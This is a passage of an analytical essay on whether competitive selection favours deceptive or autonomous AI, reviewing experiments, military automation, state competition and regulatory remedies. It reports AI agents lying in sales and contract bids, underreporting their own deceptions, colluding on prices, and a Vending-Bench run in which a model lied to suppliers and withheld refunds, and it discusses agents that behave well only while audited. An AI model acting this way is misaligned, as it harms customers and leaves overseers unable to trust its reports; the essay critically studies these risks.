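| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral version, which had no selection. With only ten runs this could be chance (p = 0.12), but it could also be *mutation bias*. A model that rewrites a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate, and more elaborate prompts may lead to more careful working. This would be the second term in the Price formula, the average change between an individual and its successors. Some of the rise to 94 per cent may therefore come from the rewriting, although the accuracy market finished significantly above the neutral version. The token market result is more convincing, because selection there pushed accuracy down while any bias seems to have pushed it up.

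The family trees also show strong selection in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from just one of the original 20, which never happened in the neutral version. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations. But the token market had not settled after 25 rounds, since the average agent still spent about 60 units more per answer than it earned.

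The experiment shows that selection can change AI agents quickly under very simple rules. It doesn't show that this is happening to agents in use, because the experimenters imposed the bankruptcies, copying and rewriting. They think this process resembles a firm that tries several prompts, drops those that do badly and copies the rest, and the comparison seems fair. But they tested only one model on one kind of task, and their agents never traded or communicated with each other.

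### Traits that nobody pays for

When wrong answers weren't penalised, accuracy collapsed. The token market rewarded short answers, and a model that doesn't write out its working usually gets a long multiplication wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral version, so it came from the model rather than the market.

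Biologists call characteristics like these *correlated traits*. A chicken breeder who selects only for fast growth may also get birds with weak legs, because the same genes affect both. Market selection can likewise change a trait that has no effect on anyone's profit. If trait 2 changes by b for each unit of inherited difference in trait 1, then selection that shifts trait 1 by d also shifts trait 2 by about b × d.

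Suppose a company keeps the sales agents that are cheapest to run, and these tend to be cheap because they skip steps such as checking the stock. If each penny saved per order is associated with two more false delivery promises per 1,000 orders, an agent that saves 5p per order will make about ten more per 1,000. The company then ends up with agents that make more false promises, even though its manager never rewarded a false promise and may never see one.

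In his step about side-constraints, Hendrycks argues that cheating will spread because it gives agents an advantage. His conclusion could also hold for a second reason, which is that harmful conduct could spread without being advantageous itself if it accompanies a trait that is. Pilgrim and colleagues mention two possible cases. Models trained on insecure computer code became misaligned in other ways too, and models trained for human approval flattered people at the expense of accuracy.

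The same mechanism could help people. If agents that steal from their owner also tend to lie to customers, a manager who discards the ones that steal will, without trying to, be left with agents that are more honest with customers on average. Whether the effect helps or harms people depends on how the traits are correlated in a particular model, so nobody can predict it from prices alone.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the agents in the token market, which are cheap to run and useless to the customer, to Hendrycks's selfish agents. The token-market agents are selfish only in his broad sense, since they did bad work but deceived nobody and took no power. They survived only because the market paid 100 units for any answer. A buyer who checked the sums would have stopped paying, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that such agents would be less likely to succeed where somebody verifies the work.

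### Training models to win an audience

Persuasion gives an agent more opportunity to deceive than arithmetic does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for American politicians, and social-media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each message, and twenty readers, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model only on the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

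This is selection among behaviours during training, which is the kind Christiano described. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. Readers chose between a trained model's message and the original model's, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had achieved nothing. GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. The results for falsehoods under the second training method were:

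| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with falsehoods, before | Messages with falsehoods, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

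El and Zou report these changes mainly as relative increases, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40 per cent, but only from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The increase is clearer in Qwen's social-media posts, where the number of false posts rose from about 17 to 49.

The table gives only mixed support to the claim that falsehood helps agents succeed. Qwen's pitches became less truthful but hardly more successful. Llama's posts became more popular while its false posts fell from about 80 to 57. El and Zou found a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten comparisons, but each comparison seems to rest on only three versions of a model, the original and two trained ones. They also repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and similar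 facts instead of by personality. Misleading pitches and populist campaign language still increased on average, but disinformation in the election task didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

El and Zou also tested whether the gains would carry over to real people. In 925 comparisons, human participants said 520 times (56 per cent) that the trained Llama's product description would make them more likely to buy, almost exactly the rate among simulated readers. This is some evidence that descriptions that win in the simulation would also win outside it. But the participants didn't spend any money or receive a product, so they couldn't find out that a case described as silicone was made of something else. El and Zou note that real users might punish invented claims.

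AI suppliers can limit what their customers select for. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's training service rejected the job because it blocks election content. They met no similar barrier for the sales or social media tasks.

### Bidding for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about deception. In each of 50 invented scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each bidder knew its own real abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. A second copy of GPT-4o, which knew the private facts, counted the false claims. After a session, the agent reviewed it, wrote a lesson and revised its own instructions.

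Six models took part, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the models won 2 to 10 per cent of contracts before the revision and 20 to 48 per cent after it. The share of their turns that contained a deception rose for all six models, and for GPT-5 it went from 64 to 78 per cent.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no population in which strategies could spread and each agent revised its instructions only once. Deception also didn't emerge from the competition, because the agents had already told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any revision. The win rate changed much more than the lying did, so the agents may mostly have learned to write better bids.

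Other results in the paper also make it hard to say that lying won the contracts. In one version, pairs of models argued over several turns and could challenge each other's claims. When the researchers explicitly permitted deception, the models lied more often, but their recorded win rate rose in none of the seven pairings and fell by at least four points in five. When the researchers told agents to revise their instructions towards honesty, Gemini won every contract. But with this guidance, Gemini and Kimi-K2 made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance, although a smaller share of their turns contained false claims.

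A test of how well strategies transferred to new jobs gives better support for the constraint premise. The researchers took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen3-Max won every time with strategies from deception-guided revision, while Qwen3-Max won 67 per cent of the time with one from honesty-guided revision. A plausible reason is that a dishonest bidder can claim relevant experience for any job, but an honest pitch has to fit the facts of each one. With nine scenarios, though, the difference for Qwen3-Max is only about three contracts.

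Deception-guided agents also became worse at reporting their own conduct. When asked to assess their statements, guided Gemini and Qwen3-Max agents failed to acknowledge about 30 per cent of their deceptions, whereas unguided agents acknowledged all of theirs. A firm relying on its agents' own reports would therefore have missed some of these lies.

The arena ends when the client picks a winner, so nobody finds out whether the winner can do the work. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out reputation over time. A real client who got a late and faulty product would complain, refuse to pay, or warn others. The experiment is a fair model of markets where buyers never learn whether the work was good, but a poor model of markets with repeat customers.

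### When agents cooperate

AI agents can also harm customers by competing less. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied simulated markets with two sellers, each run by an AI agent that set the price of one product. The agents saw each other's past prices but not each other's costs or sales, and couldn't exchange messages. After each set of markets, another AI model read the complete records and rewrote a page of general advice for both sellers, aiming to raise profits. Tian forbade that model from using the advice to pass secrets.

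Economists compare prices in such a market with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the set of prices at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and the monopoly benchmark is what a single owner of both products would charge. Tian's agents charged more than the competitive benchmark even before they received any advice. Rewriting the advice three times didn't significantly change their total profit, but it made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to the monopoly level (p = 0.03). The advice came to recommend steady discounts relative to the rival and avoiding equal prices. It also worked in markets with different demand, which the optimising model had not seen.

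Optimising for profit therefore kept and stabilised a practice that costs customers money, but didn't create it. Both sellers also received the same advice from a model that had read both sets of accounts, which rivals would not normally allow. A more realistic setup would have Ashby and Barlow buy their pricing agents from one supplier that learned from all its clients. Collusion also weakens the competitive pressure Hendrycks relies on, since two shops that have stopped undercutting each other have less reason to dismiss the employee who approves decisions.

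Cooperation among agents can also evolve over generations. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents each started a game with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired the agents, and one of each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice. The richer half survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. The cycle ran for ten generations.

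An agent that gives nothing is always better off in that round, so one might expect selection by wealth to produce misers. It need not do so if donors can see how a recipient has treated others. The standard theory says that helping only those with a good record can resist misers if

q × b > c,

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. Here b is twice c, so donors would have to know the record more than half the time. The game gave every donor some information about the recipient's past conduct.

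The outcome depended on the model. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed increasingly intricate ways to reward givers and punish misers, and scored highest. Those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well, and those based on GPT-4o became more distrustful over the generations and did worst. Results also varied a good deal between runs with the same model. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the study had no neutral version, so the changes may have come from how the models wrote new strategies and not from selection.

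Despite this problem, the study is a useful warning against predicting the result from the selection rule alone. The rule kept the richest agents in every case, yet trust grew in one population and declined in another. All three models are now old, and newer ones could behave differently. The game also had no human players, so it is evidence about whether agents will cooperate with each other, as Hendrycks expects, but not about whether they will cooperate with people. Tian's sellers show how agents can cooperate with each other without cooperating with people.

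### Simulated businesses

One could test the constraint premise directly by having the same agent run the same business many times, with and without a rule against cheating, and comparing the profits. Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, provides much of the setup for such an experiment. An agent runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, negotiating by email, ordering stock and setting prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. The simulation records the agent's messages and balance, so people can compare its conduct with its profit.

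In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any model it had tested before. The model had also lied to suppliers, told customers about refunds it didn't pay, and agreed prices with competing machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, which is close to having no side-constraints.

A more capable model would probably earn more and also think of more tricks, so the dishonesty may not have produced the profit. Withholding a few small refunds can't account for much of a year's income, though a price agreement might. To find out whether dishonesty raised profits, a tester would have to hold the model fixed and change only the rule.

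Such a test might need many runs. Suppose final balances vary between runs by about 20 per cent of the average. To have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent advantage from cheating, a tester would need about 63 runs of each version. Detecting a 2 per cent advantage would take about 1,600. An advantage of that size would matter to a firm's owners, but a test with a handful of runs would miss it.

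Competition in simulated businesses can also help customers. In 2024, Qinlin Zhao and colleagues built a simulated town where restaurants run by AI agents competed for diners, who were also AI agents. The diners chose where to eat and gave feedback, and competition improved the quality of what the restaurants offered. Unlike the client in the bidding arena, the diners could judge what they had bought.

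### People in a simulated AI race

The competitors in all these experiments were AI agents, but people still decide how cautiously to develop AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people make that choice when they have a rival, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

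In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

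For players who never change their choice, the average earnings over a race are:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whether the rival plays Safe or Unsafe. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival, so its choice depends largely on what it expects the rival to do. Both earn far more at these levels if they both play Safe.

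From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often people chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the early results.

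They then looked for other explanations, and the clearest was the rival's last move. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In another, which accounted for some pairs being more cautious than others overall, the estimate was much smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

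The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each additional step of lead. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead lean slightly towards more Unsafe choices with a larger lead.

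The experiment tests how people respond to a rival, which is part of Hendrycks's premise about competitive pressure. It doesn't test selection. Since every participant had a rival, it also can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. If the harm fell on outsiders instead, a player would have even less reason to choose Safe.

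Fernández Domingos and Han add selection in a separate model. Its population uses four strategies. Two always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, and the other two start with one of these and then copy the rival's last move. Members compare earnings and sometimes switch. If strategies A and B earn f_A and f_B, a member who uses B switches to A with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β × (f_A − f_B)]),

where β is the strength of selection. When β is high, the most common strategy is to be always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, to start Unsafe and then copy at 60, and to start Safe and then copy at 90.

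The model also shows how a first move could have lasting effects. If two copiers make the same first move, whether Safe or Unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race. In the experiment, too, players who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it more often later.

But the model fits the participants' choices best with a β of only 0.01 and frequent random changes of strategy. At that β, a member who sees another strategy earning 30 units more switches to it about 57 per cent of the time, whereas at a β of 2 the switch would be practically certain. The participants' unsafe choices therefore seem to come more from habit, imitation of the rival and noise than from strong selection for the strategy that earned the most.

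## Does rivalry between states select for autonomous AI?

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race could win or lose a few pounds, whereas a government that falls behind a rival may fear losing a war. This fear is a large part of Hendrycks's argument. He writes that competition, "be it economic or national", will lead people to hand decisions to AI, and he expects countries that resist to lose out, just like companies that resist.

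Hendrycks and colleagues describe the military version of the argument. Sensors on a modern battlefield produce more information than officers can take in, so an army uses AI to sort it. The army can then find and strike targets sooner. This leaves less time to respond, so the enemy automates some of its own decisions to keep up. Each side keeps shortening the other's time to respond until nobody can follow the battle quickly enough to direct it, and commanders have to let AI decide.

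They illustrate this with a story in which officers insist for years that a person must make the major decisions. The officers would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. Then one side's system retaliates against an attack that isn't happening. The other side's system strikes back, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a "flash war" to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and shares lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The comparison supports their claim that machines can magnify an error before people step in. But the market recovered quickly, partly because exchanges could halt trading and cancel some of the trades. No equivalent authority could halt a war between two armies or undo its effects, so a flash war could be worse.

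### Is it rational to take the risk?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a leader facing a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without AI weapons might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, even if that could mean human extinction. Whether this is rational depends on how bad defeat would be and how likely the war is.

Suppose two equally strong states expect to fight each other. If only one automates its forces, it wins 99 per cent of the time. Each automated army also brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins both states. Count victory as 1, defeat as 0.5 and the disaster as 0. If both automate, the chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each state then has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.81 × 0.75, or about 0.61. The results for one state are:

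| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Automate | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does, yet when both automate, each gets 0.61 instead of the 0.75 it could have had. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this trap.

The incentive to automate disappears if defeat is less bad. Once defeat is valued above about 0.82, each state does better by keeping human control whatever the other does. The incentive also disappears if war is only a possibility. With defeat at 0.5 again, but a 10 per cent chance of war and the same risk of disaster, a state that keeps human control expects 0.98 against a cautious rival and 0.86 against an automated one, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 if it automates. So the calculation is much more persuasive for leaders who are already fighting or think war is close than for everyone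 else. However, a state with far weaker forces might have to give way to its rival without any war.

Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI, but leaders who believe there is a race may act as if war were close.

### Selection among states

Hendrycks's claim that resisting countries lose out resembles a well-known theory of international relations. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states that must look after their security or risk decline and destruction to firms that must make profits or risk bankruptcy. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (2022), Rendall traces this reasoning to Alchian and Friedman, although Waltz cited neither.

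Waltz described two ways practices spread among states. *Competition* weeds out states that behave imprudently, and *socialisation* leads the others to imitate whoever is doing well. He did not need to assume that leaders calculate wisely. *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, quotes his view that states which "conform to accepted and successful practices more often rise to the top", while others "fall by the wayside". On this theory, if armies that leave decisions to machines win more often, they will come to dominate, whatever their governments first thought of the idea.

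One objection is that a market has thousands of firms, many of which close every year, while there are fewer than 200 states and they rarely disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines *state death* as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) reports that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point. A reviewer quoted on the publisher's page for her book *State Death* says that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

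These figures imply that only about half a per cent of states died each year, compared with about 8 per cent of American firms. About half the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. Fazal names only a few cases, including North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's failed attempt to absorb Kuwait in 1990. The American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq also fit her definition, though neither country lost its borders. She attributes the change mainly to a norm against conquest that the United States helped to enforce, but also mentions nuclear weapons, which made conquest more dangerous, and trade, which made it less profitable. She wrote the article because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had put the norm in doubt. If conquest became common again, so would the kind of selection that Waltz's comparison with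 bankrupt firms suggests.

Even before 1945, a state's survival depended partly on its location, not just on the quality of its army. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states caught between two rivals were especially likely to die, and that the link between power and survival was tenuous. Poland vanished from the map for over a century after its neighbours divided it. Rendall quotes a comparison of Switzerland and Sweden, which Germany left alone in the Second World War, with Belgium and Norway, which it conquered. It is hard to believe that the quality of their foreign policies explains the difference. Such accidents of location would average out among thousands of states, but among half a dozen great powers a single accident can determine which practices look successful.

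There is some evidence on the other side. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that Lemke's study of states and other territory-holding groups since 1810 supports the view that defeat makes their death more likely. But the findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than Waltz's kind of theory.

### Losing rank

Waltz answered the objection that states seldom die by comparing great powers to large firms in an industry with few competitors, which seldom go bankrupt but whose fortunes rise and fall. Rendall thinks this is a good reply, but points out that it implicitly changes what *fitness* means. A fit state is now one likely to have influence, not just one likely to survive. In his example, Walmarts shape the market even though corner shops outnumber them.

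The reply supports Hendrycks's conclusion, which is about the most influential AI agents. If the three or four strongest states relied on autonomous AI, his conclusion could hold even if a hundred others did not. But the reply also implies that resistance is less dangerous than he suggests. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all stopped competing as great powers, and they outlasted several stronger states. A country that kept people in charge of its forces might also lose rank but survive, provided its neighbours left it alone or its allies protected it. Few American or Chinese leaders would accept a loss of rank, but that is because they want to keep it, not because their states would disappear without it.

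### Imitation, fear and careers

If defeat rarely removes a state, autonomous weapons must spread mainly because existing governments decide to adopt them. Change within firms similarly outpaces selection between them.

Rendall compares the two ways a state's practices can spread to having babies and having students. A state can found colonies that grow into great powers, but he thinks the United States is the only clear case. Far more often, other states copy its practices. His example is modern nationalism, which enabled Napoleon's France to conquer half of Europe. Germany copied it, unified, and then eclipsed France. So a military practice can spread even when it eventually hurts the state that began it, and automated warfare might spread this way too.

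Copying a practice requires judging that it works, and armies have less evidence for this than shops do. A shop learns from its sales every day, but many armies go decades without fighting an equal opponent. In the meantime they judge by exercises, other countries' wars and their own fears. A weapon that doesn't work very well can spread through fear, because misjudging a rival's strength seems much more dangerous than buying something unnecessary.

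Internal politics also plays a part. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the land's value usually can't explain why states since 1945 have so often seized tiny pieces of territory, and even fought over them. They find that the causes often lie in the careers of military officers, who gain from being seen to act. An officer might promote an autonomous weapon for the same reason. Voters can push in the other direction. Rendall argues that competition between states favours expansion, while elections favour politicians who put security first, because citizens of liberal democracies value it. Autonomous weapons could weaken this check. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the return of dead soldiers has often turned the public against a war, and a leader who sends machines does not have to face this.

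All three are choices that people can make differently. A government that copies its rival out of fear might stop if it learned that the rival's weapons were unreliable.

### When approval takes too long

How much a cautious army loses by requiring human approval depends on the task. Suppose a missile travelling at 300 metres a second comes into view 30 kilometres from a ship, giving the crew 100 seconds to respond. If an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, she can easily deal with one missile, but approving shots at twelve arriving together would take three minutes, and the ship would be lost. She could instead approve the whole defence once and let the machine choose the order of fire. Navies have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since the 1980s, so states were willing to drop approval of each shot for this job long before modern AI. They did not then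 drop it everywhere, which suggests that the pressure to do so is specific to tasks where seconds matter.

A broken radio link, like a shortage of time, can favour autonomous weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that jamming limits weapons that people steer from a distance, and the war in Ukraine has made this the most practical reason for autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. It said afterwards that some drones that lost their signal had used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads had gone off automatically when they reached their targets. People had chosen those targets beforehand, so the machines carried out the last part of a decision made mainly by humans.

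Other evidence for fully autonomous killing is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that autonomous drones were probably first used in battle in Libya in 2020. The United Nations report behind this claim described weapons programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that they had killed anyone in that way. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a 2020 contest in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil, but it took place in a simulator that gave the AI exact information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has.

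Many military decisions allow plenty of time. If a person spends ten minutes approving an attack on a bridge, the delay does the army almost no harm, since the bridge will still be there. The most dangerous decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons, may also allow more time than it does in the flash war story. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack can put some of them on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find. It can then wait and check whether a warning is real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues use this case to show the danger of automatic retaliation, but it also shows that delay can be what an army most needs, so a sensible commander may want to keep it.

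### What commanders want from a machine

Commanders have strong reasons to want predictable weapons. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. When an army's weapons kill its own side or ignore an order to stop, the army bears the harm itself and notices it immediately, so it has every reason to correct them. Selection by armies should therefore favour obedience, as selection by shop owners does, unless an AI conceals its disobedience until a war.

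Harm to foreign civilians is different because its victims have no say in which weapon the army buys. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that commanders can sometimes gain by ignoring the laws of war, and that automation would make this easier because they could blame the machine. The constraint premise is therefore more plausible for war than for most trades, but only for limits that protect outsiders. Even so, an army that breaks those limits may lose allies or supplies if its conduct becomes known.

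Official rules allow weapons a good deal of autonomy. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, officials are to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. This is almost exactly the attitude that Hendrycks predicted, though it came from the defense secretary's decision in peacetime and not from a military defeat.

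Selection can be much faster within an army than between states. Since 2025, Ukrainian drone units have earned points for hits they confirm on video and spent the points on equipment in a government-run online market. Units that score more hits get more drones, and designs that produce hits get more orders. This deliberately designed scheme has variation, retention and differential fitness. Officials influence what it favours by choosing what earns points, and they could also deduct points for hitting the wrong target.

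### Competitors that also write the rules

A state, unlike a firm, can also require human approval in all its shops at once. Ashby and Barlow might then both lose trade to a foreign shop. The cost to the country depends on how much the rule slows growth. A rule that cut growth by 0.2 percentage points a year would leave the economy about 4 per cent smaller after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. A cut of one point would leave it about 18 per cent smaller. Governments accept costs like the smaller one for many other purposes, and no state has disappeared because of them.

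But the government that writes the rules is also a competitor, and may exempt itself. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes rules on human oversight for high-risk systems, yet it does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the pressure to be strongest in these exempt areas.

As a large customer, a government can also push its own firms towards fewer limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. Within days OpenAI reached an agreement with the department and said that it had kept similar limits. These limits covered what customers may do with a model, not how the model behaves, so the case bears only indirectly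 on the constraint claim. It does show a state using a power that no rival firm has against a firm because of the limits it had set.

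## What could weaken or redirect the selection?

The US Defense Department punished Anthropic for setting limits, but governments can also make such limits profitable. Natural selection needs variation, retention and differences in fitness, so a remedy can act on any of the three. It can keep dangerous AI systems out of use, prevent anyone from copying them, or make them less profitable than safer ones.

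### Keeping dangerous systems out

A ban or a licensing scheme reduces variation, because firms then have fewer designs to choose from. Since 2 December 2026, for example, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the European Union (EU) that make intimate images of people without their consent. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission began by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading. This way, it does not have to find every developer.

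A ban can work even if inspectors miss most offenders. Suppose that cheating agents leave 1.2 successors for each one that an honest agent leaves, and that inspectors remove a share d of the cheats in every cycle before they leave any. The cheats lose ground if

1.2 × (1 − d) < 1,

so inspectors need to catch only about 17 per cent of them each time. They can't stop looking, though, because faulty training and careless instructions keep producing new cheats. If 1 per cent of honest agents' successors turn out to be cheats, and inspectors catch 30 per cent per cycle, cheats settle at about 6 per cent of the population.

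The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally likely to catch any cheat. If they catch only careless ones, the careful ones keep their whole advantage and spread as if there were no ban. A ban is much easier to enforce against an app that openly undresses people in photographs than against an agent that lies when nobody is checking.

Licensing has two further weaknesses. A model's licence doesn't cover the instructions a customer gives the model, so Barlow could buy a licensed agent and tell it not to get caught. And if a regulator licenses only two or three agents, most shops will use the same ones, and a single fault could affect them all at once.

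### Preventing copies

A ban on self-copying agents, which even Boudry supports, would keep people in control of which systems multiply. A government can also restrict who may hold a model's *weights*, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised changes or transfers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Developers' own security staff would do most of the enforcing. Companies that rent out computing power could help, since a copy needs a computer to run on.

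A single failure of these limits would be permanent, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Suppose 20 developers hold dangerous models, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing one through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is then about 33 per cent in a year and 87 per cent in five. With three such developers it would be about 6 per cent in a year, which is an argument for keeping their number small.

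Much retention would continue even with perfect security. Ashby can copy Barlow's way of doing business without copying its files, and AI systems can pick up each other's habits from public writing, as they did with Sydney.

### Changing what pays

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others, so it reduces the profit from careless AI. Victims and courts enforce it, so it works only if a victim notices the harm and can trace it to the firm. It also fails if the damage exceeds what the firm can pay.

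Compulsory insurance can give a firm a reason to prevent damage larger than the firm is worth. Suppose a firm worth £2 million runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £50 million of damage, and an employee who halved that chance would cost £100,000 a year. The owners can lose only their £2 million, so the employee would save them just £10,000 a year on average, and they won't hire one. But an insurer that had to cover all the damage would charge at least £500,000 a year, and could charge £250,000 less if the firm had the employee, which would more than cover the employee's cost. This works only if the insurer can judge the risk. If many firms used the same agent and it failed everywhere on the same day, the insurer might not be able to pay either.

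Audits affect fitness indirectly, by giving customers, insurers and courts information they can act on. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours no alignment at all until people judge AI systems accurately enough, and good audits could raise that accuracy. But an AI system that cheats carefully will behave well during an audit. Also, if developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that gives failing results will lose clients to more lenient ones, so competition among auditors can select for leniency. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors to companies.

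Governments can reward suppliers that meet their conditions by buying from them. These conditions are simple to enforce, because officials can refuse to sign a contract. But a supplier can sell a careful version to the government and a less careful one to everyone else, and the government may itself want the less careful version.

A tax could cancel the gain from autonomy. If dropping human approval earns Barlow an extra 2p per pound of sales, a tax of 2p per pound on sales that no person approved would remove the advantage. But Barlow could avoid the tax by hiring a clerk to approve every sale without reading it. The tax would also fall on a shop that had replaced approval with better safeguards, such as price caps and automatic cut-offs.

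### Hendrycks's proposals

Hendrycks begins with training, where he warns that people easily reward the wrong thing. He gives the example of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for saving a child from the Seine, and went on rescuing children until people found that it was pushing them in. He suggests giving AI an objective that reflects several moral views, through a simulated *moral parliament*. If people think utilitarianism has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and Kantian and virtue ethics 30 per cent each, each theory gets that share of the delegates. The delegates bargain and vote, and the AI follows the result. He says this would probably make catastrophe less likely but would not guarantee a good outcome. No objective can remove an agent that behaves well only while people are testing it.

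He therefore also wants safeguards inside the agent. One is an *artificial conscience*, a separate module that examines each action the agent considers and blocks the immoral ones, whether or not anyone is watching. Another is honesty, since people could ask an honest AI about its plans. But an AI might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe, much as 94 per cent of academics in one survey placed themselves in the top half of their field. Researchers could also study how an AI works internally, perhaps using other AI systems to inspect it, although he accepts that the networks may be too complicated to understand. He concludes that internal safeguards are necessary but not sufficient.

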